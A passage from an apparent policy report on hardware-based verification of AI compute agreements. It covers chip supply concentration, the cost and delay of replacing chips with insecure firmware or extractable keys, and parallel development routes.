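New chips are easier to bring into a program than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators use. Inspectors could therefore register new chips at a few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this concentration may last only about as long as the most important mechanisms take to develop. China could more easily refuse such inspections if its own factories could replace TSMC's.

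### The cost of choosing a flawed base

A flaw that firmware can fix might delay a program by a few months, but a flaw in the fixed boot code, or a practical way to extract keys, could make every chip of that generation unsuitable. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced, and estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $606 billion. The real price would vary by model, and factories might need years to make that many.

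The delay could be as serious as the cost. In the illustrative schedules, a program that spent 27 months on firmware, found an unfixable flaw and only then started on new accelerators would take 95 months, compared with 68 if it had started on new accelerators at once. Trying firmware first still takes less time on average if the chance of such a flaw is below about 60%, but that calculation ignores what a prover might do while the verifier trusts false reports.

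Starting more than one route at once avoids most of this risk. If the firmware failed after 27 months, work on new accelerators would already be well under way. Added hardware is a cheaper fallback. Baker and colleagues suggest that network taps and external sensors could be fitted to insecure chips, so owners could keep most of the $120 billion worth of GPUs.

Testing the existing chips thoroughly before a treaty depends on them would also cost relatively little. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside effort to develop a working version of their system would cost $10 million to $100 million, and even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of the cost of replacing 4 million H100s. Laboratories could start by testing whether a state can extract the attestation key from an H100, since this question affects the firmware schedule most. They can buy the chips and try it now.
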